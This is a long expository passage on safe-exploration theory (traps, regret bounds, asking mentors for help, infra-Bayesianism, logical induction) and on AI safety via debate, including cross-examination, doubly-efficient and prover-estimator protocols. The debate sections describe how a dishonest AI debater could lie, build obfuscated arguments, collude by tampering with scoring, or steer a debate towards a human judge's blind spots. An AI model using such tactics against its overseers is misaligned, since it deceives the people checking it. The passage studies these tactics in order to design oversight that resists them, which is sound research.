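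*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an equivalent pair of worlds and calls the bad room a trap, a state that makes regret grow in proportion to T once the agent enters it. The argument covers every algorithm, so a trained neural network with no information about the doors is in the same position as AIXI.

Most regret bounds assume away the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some theorists assume that the agent can recover from any state. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the agent after each one or measure its regret in each episode from the state its earlier mistakes left it in. Kosoy points out that an agent can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret by that last measure. Algorithms that achieve this over sufficiently general classes of environments end up entering every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft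 or a surgical robot whose simulator omits some important details.

### Exploring until destroyed

An asymptotically optimal agent is one that eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever computable environment it is in. This is a weaker demand than low regret. An agent locked in the bad room meets it, since no policy could do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this demand is dangerous. Their main theorem, applied to the agent's own destruction, has three conditions:

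- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. In every computable environment, with probability 1, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from its current position shrinks to zero.
- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach maximal reward forever.
- Destruction remains accessible. Some recognizable situation recurs endlessly, and from it a fixed, computable course of action would destroy the agent within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε above zero.

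Such an agent will be destroyed with probability 1 unless destruction stops being accessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer be destroyed incapacitated, because almost anything that can act freely in the real world can also destroy itself. They prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, but in that case the dangerous situation has to take up a positive share of all time steps.

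The proof relies on environments the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has pulled a dangerous lever ten times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh pull. The agent must approach optimal behaviour in that environment too, so it has to pull again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of pulls. If each pull destroys the agent with probability 1%, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is 0.7%.

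The theorem sets no time limit, so an agent might pull the lever once a century. Its most unrealistic condition is that the agent must behave near-optimally in every computable environment. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, even though he might be missing out on something wonderful. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal either and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable in the circumstances.

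The theorem is therefore a reason not to make asymptotic optimality a design goal. It would predict a trained system's behaviour only if the system kept trying dangerous actions long after they had turned out badly. Researchers could test this in a simulator with permanent hazards by measuring whether the rate of such attempts falls to zero after a few bad outcomes. If it does, the theorem does not describe the system.

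### Asking someone who knows

An agent can't tell the doors apart alone, but it can learn from an advisor who can. In Kosoy's scheme, the agent may delegate any action to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. For the two doors, one hypothesis would be "the good room is on the left, and the advisor opens the left door", and the other would be its mirror image. Neither door is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. If the advisor opens the left door, the agent drops the mirror-image hypothesis, so one delegation is enough to identify the good room.

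Over a longer life, the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action in each state. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can learn to outperform it.

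Kosoy measures time by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. Total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 0.1 per step and about 10 delegations, while a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 per step and about 100 delegations.

However, Kosoy's worst-case bound also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so even if every other factor were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon passed about a trillion steps.

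Cohen, Catt and Hutter also propose an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Mentee considers every computable environment, and they prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's while its rate of deferring falls to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes Mentee makes while acting on its own beliefs. They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

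Cohen and Hutter addressed those mistakes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. A single parameter sets how many models it considers. Given an assumption about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even one its designers never thought of. It also defers to a mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. But this caution also rules out unprecedented successes, and the agent needs unlimited computation to weigh its models.

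### Counting catastrophes

Sublinear regret is too lenient a standard when errors are catastrophic. A regret of √T over T steps is a good result on a slot machine, but if each lost unit were a fatal crash, it would allow 100 crashes in 10,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore defines the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period. A risk of 0.1% per step leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The total regret, not just the average, has to fall towards zero as the period gets longer.

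The first result is negative. Without further assumptions, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also requires local generalization, meaning that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a mentor's judgement of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as safe for an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot.

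*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. In its algorithm, a default learner predicts the mentor's action and occasionally asks the mentor at random to check its predictions. A safety rule then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks again.

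The number of questions depends on how many such situations the agent needs to cover everything it might meet. Covering a line to within a distance of 0.1 takes about 10 points, a square about 100 and a ten-dimensional space about 10 billion. If n numbers describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The average regret per step therefore shrinks only as T to the power −1/(2n + 2):

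| Numbers describing a situation, n | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 0.18 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which make the bound even weaker. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could improve the bounds a good deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

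Regret here is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with zero regret is mediocre if its mentor is. Kosoy's agent can surpass its advisor, but this stronger guarantee assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, so that the agent eventually encounters nothing new.

Later work keeps some of this structure but changes the assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner abstain, in a setting where a single action can cause unlimited loss. It proves two impossibility results, and its cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret if all inputs come from one fixed distribution. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and falls back on it when necessary. Part of its regret in each episode comes from falling back. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for expert answers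 and learns to correct them. Its total cost is sublinear relative to an informed oracle, but the proof assumes that the loss in each round is bounded, so it doesn't apply to catastrophes.

Expected regret can also mislead because it averages over many possible runs, and a deployed system may get only one. Suppose an agent's stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% with equal probability at each step. The average over all possible runs rises by 5% per step, reaching about 131 times the original stake after 100 steps. A typical run, with 50 gains and 50 losses, ends with 0.5% of the stake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses reward processes in which the average over many runs differs from the long-run average of a single run, and gives a simple example that state-of-the-art algorithms fail to solve.

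### Worlds outside the hypotheses

Kosoy's proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, the same "grain of truth" that AIXI's prediction theorems need. This is unrealistic because the physical world is too large for an agent inside it to model completely. Delegation is part of Kosoy's wider learning-theoretic agenda, whose goal is a mathematical theory of agents with safety guarantees in the form of regret bounds. One of the agenda's main aims is to remove the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

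Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020. It allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over the set.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow a process too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary Bayesian learner has no correct hypothesis and may become confident in a wrong one. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis that even bits are 0 and odd bits could be anything. Its best policy is to guess 0 on even steps and toss a coin on odd ones. This earns 0.75 per step on average whatever the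 odd bits are, as long as they don't depend on its coin tosses. Regret is the shortfall from 0.75, the most an agent could guarantee if it knew the true partial description.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), by Kosoy, proves upper and lower regret bounds for slot machines described in this way. Alexander Appel and Kosoy extended the approach in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). One kind of hypothesis they consider gives a single recommended action for each state and a minimum average result for taking it, but no prediction about other actions. An agent can use such a hypothesis without modelling most of its environment.

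The guarantee is weaker because the standard of comparison is lower. If the agent's only hypothesis about the two doors is "either could be the good one", the best it can guarantee is an expected reward of T/2, which it gets by tossing a coin. Its regret by the infra-Bayesian measure is zero, although it has a 50% chance of being stuck in the bad room forever. The theory helps with unmodelled detail, but it can't make up for missing information about a trap.

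Some evidence suggests that the approach works in practice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an implementation that matched a Bayesian agent on ordinary two-lever machines and could also learn when some of the uncertainty had no available probabilities. These problems are far smaller than the tasks language models perform.

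### Learners with limited computation

A Bayesian agent is also supposed to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. No computer meets that standard, since working out the consequences may take longer than the agent has to decide. Logical induction replaces that standard with one that a program can meet.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50% and will buy or sell at that price. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited possible losses could make unlimited profits by trading with it.

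A reasoner that prices shares in the statements "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on soon reaches digits that it can't compute in time. If it kept pricing these shares at 15 cents, a simple trader could sell one of each. About a tenth of the statements should be true, so the trader would gain 5 cents per share on average, or $50 after 1,000 shares, and its gains would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that logical inductors learn such frequencies. They also learn patterns in mathematical truths, often long before they can check the individual cases, and acquire accurate beliefs about their own beliefs.

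The market considers every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with what a theorem prover has established so far, so even an unprovable statement can have a sensible price. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if the market simply paid out when somebody found a proof, it would put a price on provability instead of truth.

Unlike the bandit bounds, logical induction doesn't guarantee anything by a stated time. A trader's profits must stay finite, but they may be very large before the prices settle. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which provides no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task.

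Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems and has hypotheses that recommend choices and predict rewards. It has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that achieve the high rewards they predict. Suppose that at each step it can take 0.6 for certain or bet that a distant digit of π is even, which pays 1 if the digit is even. An ideal reasoner would compute the digit. The bounded agent tests simple rules that predict more than 0.6 from the bet, finds that the bet pays less than they predict, and takes the 0.6.

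A computer with limited resources can meet this criterion, which makes it more realistic than AIXI. But testing every hypothesis infinitely often destroys the agents in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem. A hypothesis that predicts great rewards for opening a dangerous door is easy to compute, and the agent couldn't dismiss it for good after finitely many failures. The criterion suits decisions that an agent can repeat and survive, such as bets on digits.

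### What still separates these learners from neural networks

Regret bounds improve on arguments about optimal policies because they apply to a learner that still makes mistakes, and they show how large the mistakes can be. Their negative results apply most readily to real systems. The two-door argument holds for any learner, but an upper bound on regret holds only for the algorithm in the theorem, and developers of neural networks use other algorithms.

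The upper bounds are also very loose. Plaut and colleagues' bound weakens in proportion to a measure of how flexible the class of possible policies is. For neural networks, that measure grows at least as fast as the number of weights, which can be in the billions. Real networks do much better than such bounds suggest. For example, the error of Vyas and colleagues' image network fell as the amount of data to the power −0.307, while the asking-for-help bound has an exponent of −0.005 even with only 100 dimensions. Test error and regret are different quantities, but the gap suggests that networks exploit regularities that a worst-case analysis leaves out. A useful bound would have to assume those regularities, and nobody has yet stated them precisely.

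Some of these methods are easier to compute than others. Kosoy's agent keeps explicit probabilities for a short list of hypotheses, which takes little computation. The agent that asks for help has to represent a fine grid of all the policies its mentor might be following, though Plaut and colleagues expect that existing techniques could avoid building the grid explicitly. Mentee and the pessimistic agent weigh an unlimited number of world-models, and researchers can only approximate these agents in small worlds.

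Recognizing new situations is harder. The safety rule in the asking-for-help algorithm needs exact distances between situations, so Plaut and colleagues compare it to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has for neural networks. A network that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will act on its own when it should ask for help. Researchers could measure how often this happens by putting a trained agent in a simulator with permanent traps, a mentor on call and a stream of new situations. The theory predicts that as runs get longer, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total chance of entering a trap should fall. If the agent asked less often but its total chance of entering a trap kept rising, the guarantee would not transfer to it.

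Regret also presupposes a reward function, and people can seldom write down what they want. Plaut and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions. Their guarantee holds simultaneously for every reward function compatible with local generalization, but the agent can't be relied on to do better than the mentor. An assistance game, in which the agent has to infer a person's preferences from what the person does, is more ambitious. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that if the preferences can change in response to what has happened so far, every learning algorithm loses at least T/6 in some games compared with the best strategy in hindsight. These games have three possible preferences but only two actions by which the person can signal them, so more computation would not help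 the agent tell the preferences apart.

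## Debate between debaters with unlimited computation

The agents that asked a mentor for help needed a mentor who knew which actions were safe. But nobody can directly judge the answers to many of the questions people will want to ask capable AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a person who could not have worked it out alone.

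### The game

Two agents, usually named Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because only one can win. Developers would train the agents by self-play. To save human time, a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts could decide most debates.

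Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one agent has no reply that would change the judge's mind. All the possible points and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both agents always choose their strongest reply, the judge can learn from that path which proposal would win if the whole tree were searched. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

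The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about particular judges and topics. Where it is true, they hope that at every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Because the reward is zero-sum, the agents also can't both gain by colluding, as they do in the long prisoner's dilemma, unless they can tamper with the scoring. If the judge could reward both agents for appearing honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

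### From one helper to two opponents

To estimate how much an opponent adds, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computation.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that the program can check. One question in NP is whether a list of a hundred numbers contains a group that adds up to exactly 5,000. Finding such a group may take far too long, but if a helper names one, the judge only has to add it up.

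A judge needs more than one helper to decide, for example, whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. One helper can suggest a strong first move, but the judge also needs to know that every reply to it fails, and an opponent has a reason to look for a reply that works.

| Who addresses the judge | What a "yes" verdict means under perfect play | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge worked out the answer alone | P |
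| One helper | Some proof passes the judge's check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob, for polynomially many turns | Alice has a winning statement after anything Bob says, at every turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved even that it is larger than P.

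By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof constructs a judge to suit the problem, but developers have to use the people available as judges. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and consider it an open question whether human judges are good enough for debate to work.

### Twenty exchanges for a million steps

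Suppose Alice reports the result of a calculation with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, and step 700,000 is false. The earlier steps are right, and the later steps follow correctly from the false one. A judge who checked one step per second would need about twelve days to check them all.

In a debate, Alice first has to state the intermediate result at the halfway point, after step 524,288. It is correct, so Bob says that the error is in the second half. Alice then states the result after step 786,432. This one is wrong, so Bob says that the error comes before it. Each exchange halves the part in dispute:

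| Exchanges so far | Steps in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 exchanges the judge checks one step and finds it false. Alice can't avoid this by stating different midpoints, because if the starting point is agreed and the result is false, at least one half must contain a false step. If her original result is correct, she can state true midpoints throughout, and any step Bob picks will pass.

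Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one exchange, so n exchanges can settle a calculation of 2ⁿ steps. This saves work only for the judge, because Bob must know at every midpoint whether Alice's figure is right, which may mean redoing the whole calculation. If he guessed at each midpoint instead, he would reach the false step in about one in a million debates of 20 exchanges.

The method also fails when the steps involve chance. Suppose the calculation includes 20 coin tosses and Alice reports heads every time. Each result is plausible by itself, so Bob has no single step to attack, but only about one run in a million would produce 20 heads. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a later protocol in which a debater instead states the probability of each next bit.

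### Cross-examination and the judge's reading

In an ordinary debate, Alice can adapt each statement to what Bob has already asked. Cross-examination prevents this by letting Bob question a saved copy of Alice. The copy returns to its saved state after every question, so it remembers none of the earlier ones.

Suppose a short rule describes a network of a trillion points, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to give every two linked points different colours. The colouring is too long to write out, so Bob asks a copy of Alice for the colour of one point, resets the copy, and asks for the colour of a linked point. If Alice could remember the first question, she could always name a different colour the second time. The reset copy can't remember it, so its answers form one fixed colouring. If Alice's claim is false, every fixed colouring gives some pair of linked points the same colour,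 and a Bob with unlimited computation can find that pair.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites earlier work showing that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE, is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.

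*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. It uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which Alice writes out the result of every step and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are 2²⁰ steps, each a simple logical operation on two bits, the judge reads 23 bits: the 20 Bob uses to identify the step, Alice's result for that step, and its two inputs.

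The same method works for the judge's own reasoning. If checking a debate would take a long calculation, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can settle every question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

They also prove a minimum number of bits that the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the values of the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look. If the answer can depend on any of a million bits, the judge must therefore read at least 20. Letting the judge choose places at random, with an error rate of up to one in three, lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

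For a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. The upper bound proved by Brown-Cohen and colleagues depends on how much calculation it takes to check the debate. If that takes a trillion logical operations, the bound is 43 bits, which is still very little reading. Their conclusion that about 20 bits are enough, however complex the question, is therefore too strong. The count of bits also leaves out the work a human judge would have to do to understand the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between real language models show the same scaling.

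### Unlimited debaters and exact play

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 result assumes debaters with unlimited computation. If Bob's computation is limited, Alice may be able to construct an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw he can't find in time. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she can also tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use the same network for both agents to keep them equally strong.

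The theorem also assumes optimal play. Suppose Bob picks the correct half with a fixed probability in each exchange, and loses the debate if he ever picks wrongly. A simple calculation then gives his chance of exposing a false claim:

| Bob's accuracy per exchange | Calculation of 2²⁰ steps | Calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.5% |

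The longer the calculation, the closer Bob has to be to perfect, as with the players in the long prisoner's dilemma.

The incentive to be honest is stronger than these figures suggest. In the theorem's version of the game, Alice always argues for "yes", so the judge wrongly accepts many false claims when Bob is weak. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, Alice chooses her own answer. If she knows the truth and can always defend it successfully, telling it remains her best strategy even when Bob catches only 12% of lies. But this requires a judge who always recognizes a good defence. For debate in general, Irving and colleagues say that the hope of honest behaviour near the equilibrium is "far from a solid argument".

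Training may also fail to bring the agents near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. One agent goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents the cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Developers can also ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end of a debate, more argument could reverse the verdict.

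### A judge without error

The verdict in the halving method depends on one final check, so a dishonest debater will look for a check that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge consistently accepts false results at 1% of the steps in the million-step calculation. If false steps were placed at random, the judge would miss one in a hundred. But Alice chooses where to put her false step, and the judge would accept it at about 10,000 places. She wins if she can make her false argument depend on any one of them. Strong optimization of a proxy reward similarly finds the answers that the proxy overrates.

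A majority vote among several judges reduces random errors but not errors that all the judges share, and people do share some. In an experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of rhetoric in a typical debate.

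The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes how to build such errors into the game. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may then change the judge's answers to any set of questions up to this fraction. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win at equilibrium only if she has an argument that survives every such change.

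Suppose ε is 1%, and each judgement that Alice relies on makes up 0.2% of all questions. If her argument is a chain of eight judgements, Bob can break it by rewriting one. If she has eight independent arguments that each rest on a single judgement, Bob would have to rewrite all eight, or 1.6% of questions, which is more than the 1% he is allowed.

This depends on which collection of questions the fraction refers to. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions within that 1%. Developers could instead take the fraction over the questions that debaters actually raise, which they can observe, but people's accuracy on those questions is then unknown. A commenter on the post objected that the judgements relevant to any one topic may be such a small share of all questions that Bob could reject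 every one of them, and asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers for comparison.

Estimating ε is partly a job for psychologists. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and say that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the cognitive and social side of these judgements. They identify an input missing from the theory but do not estimate it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly leaves each application to supply two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

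### Questions that decompose

The million-step calculation is easy to split up because each intermediate result is explicit and anyone can check a single step. Many important questions instead require weighing several kinds of evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts combine through an operation as simple as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general.

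Splitting a question may also leave parts that are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole safety assessment. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

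Unfamiliar concepts are less of an obstacle for the judge than they seem. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which both debaters accept three statements but disagree about whether a fourth follows. A judge who doesn't know what the terms mean can still check whether it does. This doesn't help with concepts that people use skilfully but can't put into explicit rules.

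The theory also assumes that the debaters can find out how the judge would answer any simple question. Li and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can all consult. Nayebi studies parties that start with different beliefs and must reach approximate agreement by exchanging messages. Even for fully rational agents with unlimited computation, the number of messages in Nayebi's protocol grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Forty yes-or-no features give about a trillion possible situations.

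Nayebi presents debate as a special case in which the two debaters must agree exactly. This requirement doesn't make debate impractical for well-defined calculations, because the judge only has to rule on one disputed step and the debaters never have to agree. It is more of an obstacle for questions about what people want. If the debaters don't know how the judge would weigh one outcome against another, they can't work it out even with unlimited computation and have to ask.

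## Debate between debaters with limited computation

With unlimited computation, Bob always finds the false step in Alice's argument. Trained networks have limited computation, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had been testing debate with human debaters, reported that this undermines the method. A dishonest debater can often construct a false argument whose flaw neither side can find, even though both know it has one. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

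### A flaw that neither debater can find

Their simplest illustration is that a quick calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation takes about ten multiplications and does not reveal the factors, 7 and 13.

Now suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about equal length. A refined version of the test shows almost instantly that she is wrong, but finding the factors would mean breaking the RSA cipher. Alice splits the candidate factors up to the number's square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does but can only guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks, and they repeat this for about 1,000 exchanges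 until the judge can test a single candidate. Alice can do this without knowing the factors, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because searching for factors is so much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano also gave a more general method. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the implication is false, because F is false. If A is false, the implication is automatically true, but her first claim is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and finding out which requires settling A. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of them false.

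The judge can't simply side with the doubter, because honest arguments also run to many steps, and a dishonest Bob can object that there must be a mistake somewhere without being able to point to it. If the judge checks ten random steps, all ten will be correct in the honest argument, and there is a 99% chance that all ten will be correct in the obfuscated one.

In debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search completely, or robust enough that their conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

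### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates with short arguments. In their basic protocol, one debater writes out a whole argument, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, or about 20 million for a calculation of a million steps. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge checks a fixed number of steps however long the argument is.

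The argument about the 617-digit number fails under these rules, because Alice would have to write out a check of every candidate factor. She could previously cover about 10³⁰⁰ candidates in 1,000 exchanges only because nobody had to list them.

The protocol also allows for human raters who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a rater is to agree, say 3/4. If Bob challenges this figure, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

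This version works only if small errors in the raters' probabilities don't add up to a large error in the answer. If each probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer has to change by less than K × δ for some modest K. The number of ratings grows as K² but does not grow with the length of the argument. With the constants in the written protocol, a single challenge takes about 20 million ratings when K is 1. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer ratings.

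Doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem for unlimited debaters, which allows the implied argument to be far too long for anyone to write down. In doubly-efficient debate, an AI system has to produce an argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the patience. A system that has learned a reliable shortcut from millions of examples may be unable to produce such an argument at any reasonable length.

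### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; protocol first released in 2025) keeps the branching debate but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them instead of pointing to a false one. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.

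Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Under the old rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the false subclaim, but now Alice gains almost nothing unless she can find a flaw in his probabilities.

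A dishonest Bob can use the same doubts against an honest argument. If Alice's true claim needs all ten subclaims, he can assign each a 10% chance of being false and reject the claim. The protocol therefore requires a stable decomposition, in which small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the answer. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. When all ten subclaims must hold, ρ is 10, which is why a 10% doubt about each can be enough to overturn a true claim.

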